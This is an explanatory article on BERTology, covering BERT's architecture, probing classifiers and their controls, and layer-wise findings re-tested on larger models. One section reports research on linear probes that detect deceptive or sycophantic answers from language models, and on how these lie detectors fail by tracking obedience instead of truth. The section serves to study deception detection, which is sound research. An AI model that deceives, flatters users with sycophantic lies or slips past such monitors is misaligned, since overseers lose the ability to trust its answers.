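# BERTology: what academic research found inside BERT, and what held up in larger language models

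## BERT and how researchers studied it

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model from Google, trained on books and Wikipedia to predict hidden words. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reported the best results of the time on eleven language tasks, including judging whether one sentence follows from another and finding the answer to a question in a passage. Researchers soon began studying what the model had learned about grammar, meaning and facts without grammatical labels in its training text, and where in the network this information was located. This research became known as BERTology. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) reviewed more than 150 studies.

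### One sentence through the model

A tokenizer first cuts the text into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. Common words stay whole, while a rarer one such as "flightless" becomes "flight" and "##less", where the hash signs show that the piece continues a word. The tokenizer also adds two kinds of special token, a classification token (CLS) at the start of every input and a separator (SEP) after each stretch of text. With these added, the four words of "my dog is hairy", an example from the BERT paper, become six tokens.

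Each token gets a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT. This vector is the sum of three learned vectors, or embeddings: one for the word piece, one for its position, and one that marks whether it belongs to the first or second text segment.

These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The layer design comes from the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built for machine translation; BERT uses the encoder half of it. Each layer begins with attention, the only step in which information moves between tokens. An attention head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score for how much the first should draw on the second. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices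 Q, K and V, the head computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of dimensions in a key vector, 64 in BERT, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a range where training works well. The softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that sum to one. If the weight from "hairy" to "dog" is 0.7, the head's output for "hairy" consists mostly of the value vector of "dog". Several heads run in parallel, each with its own matrices, and a further matrix combines their outputs.

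After attention comes the feed-forward layer, which handles each token separately. It expands the vector to four times its length, applies a nonlinear function called GELU, and shrinks the result back:

$$\text{FFN}(x)=\text{GELU}(xW_1+b_1)W_2+b_2$$

A residual connection adds each step's output to its input, and layer normalisation then rescales the sum, giving $\text{LayerNorm}(x+\text{Sublayer}(x))$. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state. Because each layer adds to the existing vector instead of replacing it, researchers can ask at which depth a property of the word becomes readable from the hidden state, and much of BERTology is about this question.

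The last step is prediction. During training, the targets are a random 15% of positions. If "hairy" is a target, a MASK token replaces it 80% of the time, a random word replaces it 10% of the time ("my dog is apple"), and it stays unchanged the other 10%. An output layer turns the final hidden state at that position into a probability for every word piece in the vocabulary, and training adjusts the weights to make "hairy" more probable. Training doesn't always use MASK because the token never occurs when people later use the model. Since any visible word might be a substitute, the model has to keep an informative vector for every token.

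BERT's second training task was next-sentence prediction. Each input had two segments, and the second followed the first in the source text half the time and otherwise came from elsewhere in the corpus. A classifier on the final CLS vector was trained to distinguish the two cases and reached 97 to 98% accuracy. Devlin and colleagues found that leaving the task out lowered the score on one question-answering benchmark by 3.5 points. But according to *A Primer in BERTology*, several later groups found that models did as well or slightly better without it.

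The model came in two main sizes:

| | Layers | Vector length | Heads per layer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12 | 768 | 12 | 110 million |
| BERT-large | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 340 million |

This training on raw text is called pretraining. It covered 3.3 billion words and took four days for each model size, on 16 specialised chips for base and 64 for large. In fine-tuning, which comes afterwards, a user adds a small output layer for one task and continues training all the weights on labelled examples. This took at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, hardware that Google rents out. Most findings about grammar in BERT concern the pretrained model, because fine-tuning on labelled sentences could itself teach the model what a test is meant to detect.

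### Masked and causal models

BERT is a masked language model, while GPT, Llama and Qwen models are causal, meaning they predict each token only from the tokens before it. The layers are nearly the same, but a causal model's attention step sets the scores for all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", BERT's hidden state for "keys" can contain information about the verb, but a causal model's cannot because the verb comes later. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT-base and a left-to-right version of it on the same data, both without next-sentence prediction. The left-to-right version scored 77.8 on a question-answering test, compared with 87.9 for the bidirectional one. Most attempts to repeat BERT findings on larger networks use causal models, so this difference complicates the comparison.

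Scoring whole sentences differs too. A causal model gives a sentence $W$ a true log probability through the chain rule, the sum of $\log P(w_t \mid w_{<t})$ over its tokens. BERT offers no such product. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, instead masked each token in turn and added up the results, a quantity called the pseudo-log-likelihood:

$$\text{PLL}(W)=\sum_{t}\log P(w_t \mid W_{\setminus t})$$

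where $W_{\setminus t}$ is the sentence with token $t$ masked. This measures how well the words of a sentence predict one another. For the phrase "San Francisco", the causal model GPT-2 gave −8.7, mostly because "San" is an improbable way to begin, while RoBERTa, a BERT variant trained on more text, gave −1.0, because it scores "San" with "Francisco" in view, which makes "San" almost certain. The same effect produces an error inside long words. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, showed that the method inflates the scores of words that the tokenizer has split, where the remaining pieces help to predict the masked one. They proposed masking the later pieces of the word as well, and found that the choice of score changes results even on tightly controlled tests.

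### What came before, and why BERT

Researchers tested networks on chosen grammatical cases before BERT existed. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) tested subject-verb agreement in LSTMs, networks that process a sentence one word at a time and carry a running state forward. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", although the singular "cabinet" is closer. Linguists call such an intervening noun an attractor. An LSTM trained specifically to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural erred in only 0.83% of cases from Wikipedia. That rate overstates its ability, because most sentences are easy. Even a version that received only the common nouns erred in just 4.2% of cases. With four attractors between the subject and the verb, the full model's error rate rose to 17.6%.

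An LSTM trained only to predict the next word did much worse, with an overall error rate of 6.78%. Google's large language model of the time, with about a billion parameters, erred in 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that word prediction alone was not enough to learn such dependencies. Results from BERT soon cast doubt on this. In 2019 Yoav Goldberg, a coauthor of that study, found that BERT's predictions for a masked verb agreed with the subject even in meaningless sentences and across distracting clauses.

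ELMo (2018) came between the LSTM work and BERT. It joined the outputs of two separately trained LSTM language models, one running left to right and the other right to left. Researchers had begun to analyze ELMo too; one study varied the depth of its language model from two layers to four, with mixed results on downstream tasks. But ELMo supplied features to other systems, whereas BERT could handle almost any task itself with one added layer, and it quickly replaced ELMo as the model researchers tried to explain.

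Researchers also studied BERT because it was accessible. Google released the code and the trained weights, so anyone could read or change every hidden state and attention weight. BERT-base was small enough for a university group to fine-tune on one graphics processor in a few hours. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,600 times as many as BERT-base.

### Four kinds of evidence

Behavioural tests use only a model's predictions. The standard one for English grammar is *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019). It has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, in 12 categories, which a program generated from templates written by linguists. One pair contrasts the acceptable "Many girls insulted themselves" with the unacceptable "Many girls insulted herself". A model passes if it assigns the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%, and the test requires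 no training on labelled sentences. Individual people agreed with the labels 88.6% of the time, and the majority vote of twenty people agreed 96.4% of the time. GPT-2 scored 81.5%. It came close to people, or did better, on agreement, but trailed them by 14 points on islands, the constructions that a question word cannot be moved out of (as in the unacceptable "Which is John fixing bikes?").

Warstadt and colleagues did not test BERT, but Salazar and colleagues found that BERT-base scored 84.2% and BERT-large 84.8%, against 82.6% for a GPT-2 model similar in size to BERT-large. They attributed the advantage to context on both sides of a word. In "The pamphlets about Winston Churchill have resembled those photographs", GPT-2 scored "has" above "have", using only the words up to "Churchill". The explanation is plausible for BERT, which had less than half of GPT-2's training text. It is less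 secure for RoBERTa, which had four times as much text as GPT-2 and made the most striking gains, around ten points on islands and similar constructions.

A good BLiMP score is also weaker evidence than it looks that a model has learned a grammatical rule. In one group of tests on question words, every model did well when the bad sentence lacked a gap it needed and failed when it contained a gap it should not have. A model that had learned the general relation between question word and gap should have done well in both cases. BLiMP's templates also draw on a limited vocabulary, so *FreqBLiMP* (2026) replaces the content words with rare ones to check whether a model's preferences stay the same. Researchers still use BLiMP on newer networks. For example, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) applied it to seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters.

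To probe a model, a researcher freezes it, collects hidden states from one layer, and trains a small classifier on them to predict, for example, whether each word is a noun or a verb. High accuracy means that the classifier can extract this information from that layer, but it doesn't show whether the model uses it. A strong enough classifier may also learn the task by itself, so later studies added control tasks.

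Researchers can study attention weights without training an extra classifier, because the model already computes them. Vaswani and colleagues had already noted that many heads in their translation model seemed to follow sentence structure. In 2019, Kevin Clark and colleagues found a head in BERT whose weights link a mention such as "she" to the earlier phrase it refers to about as well as a rule-based system does. But a weight only measures how much one token draws on another within a single head. Later steps may transform that contribution completely or make no use of it, and researchers still dispute how much a weight explains.

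Interventions change part of the network and measure the effect on its output. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) multiplied the activations of a few attention heads in Pythia 1B, a causal model, and measured BLiMP accuracy again. The change affected accuracy on sentences with question words and gaps, including types not used in the analysis of those heads. Accuracy on subject-verb agreement also improved, but only in sentences where a distracting phrase separates the subject and verb. A probe or an attention map cannot establish that a component contributes to the output.

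### Surveys of the field

Rogers and colleagues wrote a narrative survey of research on what BERT encodes and where, how to train it better, and how far it can shrink without losing accuracy. They were already critical of this research, pointing out that different probing methods can give contradictory results about the same model, and that far fewer papers had examined which information BERT uses than which information it contains.

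Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed the research on syntax more systematically in *The Grammar of Transformers*. They searched Google Scholar and followed the references and citations of six earlier reviews, with a cut-off of 31 July 2025. Of the 636 candidates they found, they excluded articles that studied other architectures or encoder-decoder models, or that had no experiments on syntax, which left 337. From these they recorded 3,074 datapoints, coding each article by model, language, grammatical phenomenon and method. Their review does not cover facts, shortcuts or most of semantics.

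BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results in the sample, and BERT with its variants for 58%. Of the articles, 69% test only English and just 19% use interventions, so most of the evidence is correlational. Graichen and colleagues attribute BERT's dominance to its early availability, strong performance and suitability for many questions. Causal models have since overtaken it in new work, but 59% of the studies in the sample examine only bidirectional models such as BERT, and 28% only causal ones. The remaining 13% compare the two and bear most directly on whether a finding about BERT carries over to causal models.

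## Probing classifiers and the controls they need

Graichen and colleagues reviewed 147 probing studies, 85% of which reported recovering syntactic information from the model. This success rate could mean that transformers learn a great deal of grammar or that probes rarely fail, and an accuracy score alone can't distinguish between the two.

### A probing experiment step by step

Part of speech is the most common example. The usual English data is the Penn Treebank, a corpus in which every word has one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The researcher runs about 40,000 training sentences through the model without changing its weights and saves one layer's hidden state for each of some 950,000 words. If the tokenizer has split a word, the researcher can average the vectors of its pieces. A linear probe then computes

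$$P(\text{tag}\mid h)=\text{softmax}(Ah+b)$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, and $A$ and $b$ are the only weights that training adjusts. Finally the probe tags held-out sentences, and the researcher repeats the procedure for other layers.

A probe's accuracy means little on its own. In the review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a score of 87.8 would be high or low. Researchers compare the score with that from always guessing the most common tag, from a probe on static word vectors (which are the same in every sentence), and from a probe on a network with random weights. Probes on random networks often score high too. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested ELMo, the LSTM model that preceded BERT. A linear probe on ELMo's first contextual layer reached 97.2% accuracy, and the same kind of probe reached 96.3% on an untrained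 LSTM placed on top of ELMo's word vectors.

The untrained layer had learned nothing about how context affects grammar, so most of the accuracy must come from the words themselves. Many English words nearly always have the same tag. If a probe can recover which word a vector stands for, it can memorise that word's usual tag during its own training and score well even if the model doesn't represent nouns or verbs as categories.

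### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang measured this capacity for memorising directly. For each word in the vocabulary they drew a random tag and assigned it to every occurrence of that word, so that "dog" might count as an adverb and "ran" as a preposition throughout the corpus. No pretraining could prepare a model for such labels, and a probe can only learn them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. These are their results on ELMo's first layer:

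| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe beats the linear one by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 on random ones. Its extra power went almost entirely into memorising, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units removed much of that power and barely reduced accuracy. The most popular way to restrain a probe was dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, but it did not reliably help.

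A linear probe isn't always the better choice, though. When the task was to find the word that each word depends on, the multilayer probe scored 92.3% and a simpler bilinear probe scored 89.0%. Some information about sentence structure may be in a form that the simpler probe cannot extract. Selectivity was poor for both, at −0.7 for the multilayer probe and 6.6 for the bilinear one.

Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer's higher accuracy could be because word identity is easier to recover from it, as it is closer to the input.

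Selectivity has had critics from the start. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) pointed out that a lookup table is an optimal solution to the control task, so maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. They saw no reason to penalise memorisation, since speakers have to memorise words too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenged the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe, showing that it fell substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. Hewitt and Liang's own figures also show control accuracy changing with the representation, but in the opposite direction. Their linear probe's control accuracy was 75.7% on the untrained layer, 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the representation. It also works best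 for properties of single words, and Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to build a control task for properties of whole sentences. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) nevertheless presents control tasks as the check on probe accuracy.

### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed measuring how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagined a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob, who both have the hidden states. Only Alice has the labels, and she must send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the hidden states make the labels easy to predict, a short message is enough.

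In the version called the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without any model, at a cost of $\log_2 K$ bits per label for $K$ possible labels, or about 5.5 bits with 45 tags. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the next one. A label to which the probe gives probability 0.5 costs one bit, and a label with probability 0.99 costs less than 0.02. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until all $n$ labels have gone through. The total is

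$$L^{\text{online}}=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where $x$ are the hidden states, $y$ the labels, $t_1<\dots<t_S=n$ the points at which blocks end, and $\theta_i$ the weights of the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. In the experiments the first block held 0.1% of the data and the blocks roughly doubled from there. A probe that needs most of the data before it predicts well runs up a large bill on the way, even if its final accuracy is excellent.

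With a two-hidden-layer probe on ELMo, the measure separated cases that accuracy confused:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags (%) | Online code, real / random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Second | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took nearly twice as many bits to encode. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. Eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave a shorter code for the real tags. They also tested a variational code, in which Alice explicitly sends the probe's weights and training prunes units that take more bits to send than they save. On the first layer, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, while the probe for random tags kept 272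 and 260.

The two codes agreed closely here, although the variational code had compressed poorly in earlier work on images. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the online code usually gives the tighter estimate. The online code is also easier to use, because it only requires training an ordinary probe several times.

ELMo's first layer represents part of speech best when measured by description length, but its second layer does when measured by selectivity. The results differ because description length allows a probe to use word identity to shorten the code, whereas selectivity subtracts what a probe can achieve by memorising words. Which layer "best encodes" a property therefore depends partly on the measure.

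### Does a hidden state contain anything new?

Pimentel and colleagues raised a more basic objection. If probing means finding out how much information a hidden state $R$ contains about a label $T$, then the natural measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing $R$ reduces uncertainty about $T$:

$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty in bits. BERT computes its hidden states from the sentence $S$ alone. By the data-processing inequality, computation on a signal can lose information about a label but never add any, so $I(T;S)\ge I(T;\text{BERT}(S))$. Pimentel and colleagues also assumed that no two sentences produce exactly the same vectors, which is very likely with real-valued vectors. One could then in principle reconstruct the sentence from the vectors, so the two quantities are equal and BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax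 as the raw text.

A probe therefore gives only a lower bound on the information a representation contains about a linguistic structure. Better probes give closer estimates, so researchers should use the most powerful probe available, contrary to the usual advice to keep probes simple. It also no longer makes sense to ask whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task, because the two are the same in terms of information.

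The experiments measured how much more information a powerful probe could extract from multilingual BERT than from fastText, a set of static word vectors. Across eleven languages, BERT gave more information about part of speech in only five, and the largest gain, in Korean, was 9% of the total uncertainty about the tag. In the other six languages the estimated gain was negative, which the theorem rules out. The negative values arose because the probes had limited training data and extracted the information in BERT less completely than the information in fastText. For dependency labels, such as subject or object, BERT did better in every language, with the largest gain, 12%, in English.

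Those impossible values suggest a reply, which is that a network can put a sentence's information into a form that later steps can easily extract. An encrypted copy of a sentence contains everything the sentence does, but it is useless without the key. Pimentel and colleagues accepted this interpretation and called for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction. Voita and Titov's codelength is one candidate, since it rises when a probe needs more data or a more complicated rule. The theoretical argument is sound, but it refutes only the claim that BERT contains grammatical information that the text lacks. Most probing studies need only the weaker claim that training makes grammar easier to extract. The codelengths support that claim. For labelling phrases, the online code took 570 kilobits on trained ELMo's first layer and 1,081 on a randomly initialised version.

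### Extractable is not the same as used

In his review, Belinkov brought these criticisms together and concluded that probes cannot support absolute claims about the quality of a representation, but that with good controls they can show which of two representations makes a property easier to extract. A model may not use a property that a probe can extract, as one experiment in the review illustrates. Belinkov, Ravichander and Hovy trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' hidden states. To test whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change the model's hidden states. Amnesic probing does this by removing the property and measuring the effect on the model's predictions.

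Probing is also limited because the researcher must choose the property beforehand and have labels for it. This applies both to edge probing, which tests relations between stretches of text, and to the structural probe, which tests for whole parse trees. Sparse autoencoders learn their features without such labels.

Graichen and colleagues counted 27 probing studies of BERT-like models from 2022, the year the review appeared in print, and 11 from 2023. They connect the fall with growing awareness of the method's limits, though the shift of interest to causal models probably contributed. They also found that probing studies report success about equally often for all kinds of syntax, whereas models' actual performance varies considerably from one kind to another. If probes measured how well a model handles a construction, the rate of reported success should vary with performance.

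### Probes for truth and deception

More recently, researchers have used probes to study false answers. A model sometimes answers a question falsely when it otherwise answers it correctly, and a probe on its hidden states might reveal this when the text alone does not. The method is the same, usually logistic regression, but the labels are now "true" and "false" or "honest" and "deceptive".

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to distinguish deceptive from honest arguments generated by Llama and Qwen models. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but reached 70 to 80% accuracy on those above 7 billion and over 90% on versions trained to reason. The researchers then repeatedly removed the direction a probe had found and trained a new probe. They found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions per model that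 a probe could use to detect deception.

*Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies about geography, in a Qwen model of only 1.5 billion parameters, separated lies from honest answers about science and history without error. But the lies shared a template across all three subjects, and the probe may have learned the template. Boxo and colleagues got a chance-level result on freer text at this model size, which makes that explanation more likely.

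Changing the kind of lie is a harder test for a probe than changing the subject. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) studied this mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on one of five types of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional or ethical) worked well on the others. But they did little better than guessing on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its own answer after a user who claims expertise prefers another. Their AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true item above a random false one, was about 0.55 on these lies, and guessing would give 0.5.

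A probe trained on all the types of truth together did well on all of them, so a shared direction does exist. But finding it required examples of each type, and the probe could still miss a new kind of lie. The shared direction also may not drive the model's answers. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, adding it to the activations slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers, while adding directions specific to one type of truth mostly strengthened that preference slightly.

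The broadest re-test is by von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. It covers eight earlier probe designs, including three that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. Three models answered factual questions both as the default assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or an astronomer who follows Ptolemy. The test was whether a probe would rank the assistant's true answers above the character's false ones. Most designs did this well, but every false answer came after a character's system prompt and every true one after the assistant's, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues then placed both answers after the character's prompt. In a separate test they set truth against obedience: the model had to put its answer to "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and the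 probe compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. The table gives AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for four of the earlier probes and a new one:

| What the probe was trained on | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a motive for honesty or deceit (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
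| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Simple facts, some with an order to answer falsely (new) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

This is another version of the word identity problem. Honest answers in the training data usually also follow instructions, and the probes had largely learned to detect obedience. The new probe's training data includes cases where the obedient answer is false, which breaks that correlation. As von Klinski and colleagues say, its perfect score in the last column is therefore unsurprising. Its 0.98 on the characters is better evidence. Other confounds remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed this test and two similar ones almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt, and nobody has identified the cause. The minimum requirement for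 such probes is testing on kinds of lie absent from the training data, as *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) does in its case study of lie detection. As of late 2026, a high score on one dataset is not enough reason to rely on a probe as a lie detector.

### The encoding probe

Another weakness of ordinary probes is that their scores for different properties are not comparable. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from wav2vec2, a transformer for speech. At the best layer for each property, a probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The tasks differ in difficulty and in their number of labels, so these figures don't show which property accounts for more of the hidden state.

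Their encoding probe reverses the direction. A regularised linear regression receives known features of a word or sound and tries to reconstruct the model's hidden state. The error is the share of variance left unexplained:

$$UV=\frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}}=1-R^2$$

where $SS_{\text{res}}$ is the squared error of the reconstruction and $SS_{\text{tot}}$ the total variation in the hidden states. The researcher then removes one group of features, fits the regression again and records how much the error rises. If grammatical category only repeated what word identity already provides, removing it would make no difference.

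In wav2vec2, removing the features for speech sounds did more damage than removing those for the speaker's identity, although the speaker was easier to decode. The contrast was sharper in a version fine-tuned to recognise speakers. An ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds from that version's top layers better than the baseline, but the features for those sounds contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction.

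For BERT-base, Shen and colleagues compared fastText word vectors with a group of syntactic features that included part of speech, dependency label and depth in the parse tree. Removing the word vectors raised the error more at every layer. Removing the syntactic features also raised it, even with the word vectors still present, so memorised word identity cannot account for everything that probes find in BERT. However, the syntactic group also included the word's position in the sentence, and BERT adds a position vector to every token at the input, so part of the group's contribution may come from word order alone rather than grammar.

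## Layers and the classical NLP pipeline

Before models like BERT, a system for analysing text was often a chain of separate programs, each relying on the output of earlier ones. In "Maria dropped the vase because she tripped", a tagger would mark "dropped" as a past-tense verb, and a parser would attach "the vase" to it as its object. Later programs would label "Maria" as a person, assign semantic roles (Maria is the one who drops something, the vase is what she drops) and resolve coreference by linking "she" to "Maria". In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) investigated whether information about these tasks appears in BERT's layers in the same order as in the pipeline. The architecture doesn't require this order, since all the layers have the same design.

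### Two measures of depth

Tenney and colleagues used edge probing, which puts all the tasks into one format. The probe receives the hidden states of one or two stretches of a sentence and predicts a label. For part of speech, it receives a single word. For semantic roles, it receives "dropped" and "the vase" and predicts the relation between them. It has no access to the other tokens, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must have reached these vectors through BERT's attention. The eight tasks were the five above, with parsing split into phrases (constituents) and dependencies, and two further tests of meaning relations. The score for every task was F1, which combines precision and recall.

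The first measure gives the probe every layer at once. Its input for token $i$ is a weighted sum of that token's vectors:

$$h_i=\gamma\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}s^{(\ell)}h_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, with layer 0 standing for the word-piece embeddings, and $\gamma$ is a scale factor. The mixing weights $s^{(\ell)}$ come from a softmax, and the probe learns them during its own training. A high weight suggests that the layer was useful for the task. The centre of gravity is the average layer under these weights:

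$$\bar{E}_s[\ell]=\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\ell\, s^{(\ell)}$$

The second measure, cumulative scoring, estimates how many layers a correct answer requires. Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes, where probe $P^{(\ell)}$ could use layers 0 to $\ell$ but nothing higher, and recorded how much each added layer raised the score on held-out data. The expected layer is the average depth of these gains:

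$$\Delta^{(\ell)}=\text{Score}(P^{(\ell)})-\text{Score}(P^{(\ell-1)}),\qquad \bar{E}_\Delta[\ell]=\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

Suppose F1 is 80 with the embeddings alone, 86 after adding layer 1, 88 after adding layer 2, and 90 from layer 10 onwards. The gains are 6, 2 and 2, so the expected layer is (6×1 + 2×2 + 2×10)/10 = 3, even though the hardest examples needed ten layers.

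On both measures, Tenney and colleagues found that part of speech came first in the 24-layer BERT-large, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The 12-layer BERT-base showed the same general order, with each task at about the same depth relative to the top of the network. Syntactic tasks depended on a few layers, whereas information for semantic tasks was spread across most of the network. Entities fit the pipeline less well. The paper's abstract places them between parsing and semantic roles, but the probe could label many of them after a single layer, while the mixing weights were skewed slightly towards the high layers.

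For many tasks the two measures gave different depths, with the largest score gains in layers 1 to 7 but the mixing weights concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shallow cues, which are enough to guess many of the labels. Part of speech is the extreme case, with 89% of tags correct at layer 0. The expected layer therefore depends heavily on how many easy examples a dataset contains. The mixing weights are also an imperfect guide to depth, because a layer with long vectors can contribute a lot to the sum even with a small weight. The evidence for a pipeline rests on the order of the tasks, since neither measure gives the depth at which BERT computes a parse.

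### When a later layer changes an earlier label

The order is an average, and individual sentences can depart from it. One of the paper's examples begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits". Using the lower layers of BERT-base, the entity probe labels "toronto" as a place. Deeper in the model, the semantic role probe identifies "toronto" as the thing being "smoked", and the entity label then changes to organisation, which is correct because "toronto" here means a baseball team. In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the probes first treat "today" as a common noun and a date. In higher layers they treat "china today" as the name of a television network, so even the part of speech, the first step of the pipeline, changes late.

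Tenney and colleagues concluded that BERT can use high-level information to revise low-level decisions, which a strict chain of programs cannot do. Their examples are suggestive but don't establish this, because they selected sentences on which the probes' predictions were uncertain, and two labels can change at similar depths without one causing the other. To show that the semantic role corrected the entity type, someone would have to alter the role information inside BERT and check whether the probes labeled "toronto" as a place again.

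### The case against

Also in 2019, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah reached a coarser version of the same conclusion in *What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?* They placed surface features in the bottom layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined both studies and found no conclusive empirical support for this layering.

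Niu and colleagues' own probe, GridLoc, considers the token's position in the sentence, the round of probe training and the random seed, as well as the layer. A probe starts from random weights, so if two layers' scores differ by a fraction of a point, another seed may reverse their ranking. The best layer after one round of training may not be the best after ten. And if a property is easy to read at the start of a sentence but hard to read at the end, an average over all tokens hides the difference. With GridLoc, they found stronger regularities than those tied to depth. They accept that BERT's structure is linguistically founded and dispute only that layer depth is the main explanation for it.

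The order may also be partly specific to BERT. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) compared BERT with XLNet and ELECTRA, two transformers trained on different tasks, using description length instead of mixing weights. It found that the models represent linguistic knowledge at different depths. If depth varies between models this similar, a task's position in linguistic theory can't alone determine where a network represents it.

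### Re-tests on larger models

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, from BERT-base to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, in six languages. They tested for a word's lemma (the dictionary form, which "walk" and "walked" share) and its inflection (the grammatical form, which "walked" and "jumped" share). Linear probes recovered the lemma with 80 to 100% accuracy in the first layers, but with much lower accuracy towards the top. In DeBERTa-v3-large, a later relative of BERT, accuracy fell from about 90% to 30%. Accuracy for inflection stayed at 90 to 100% in nearly every layer of every model, though it was somewhat lower for Turkish.

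Inflection also had high selectivity (0.4 to 0.6). Selectivity for lemmas was near zero, which is unsurprising because a lemma is an arbitrary fact about a word that a probe has to memorise. Li and Subramani's account of how the lemma fades is less clear. In one part of the 2025 version, they report that nonlinear probes recover the lemma better than linear ones in all the languages, and in another part they report the opposite.

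These results fit the pipeline only loosely. The lemma fades, which fits the idea that vectors start out as words and become more dependent on context. But inflection has no stage of its own, and neither property tests whether syntax comes before meaning. An earlier draft of the paper, *Echoes of BERT*, tested this with eight linguistic tasks on the 25 models and reported that the old order persists. Li and Subramani limited the version published in July 2026 to lemmas and inflection, so the earlier draft is the only source for the eight-task result.

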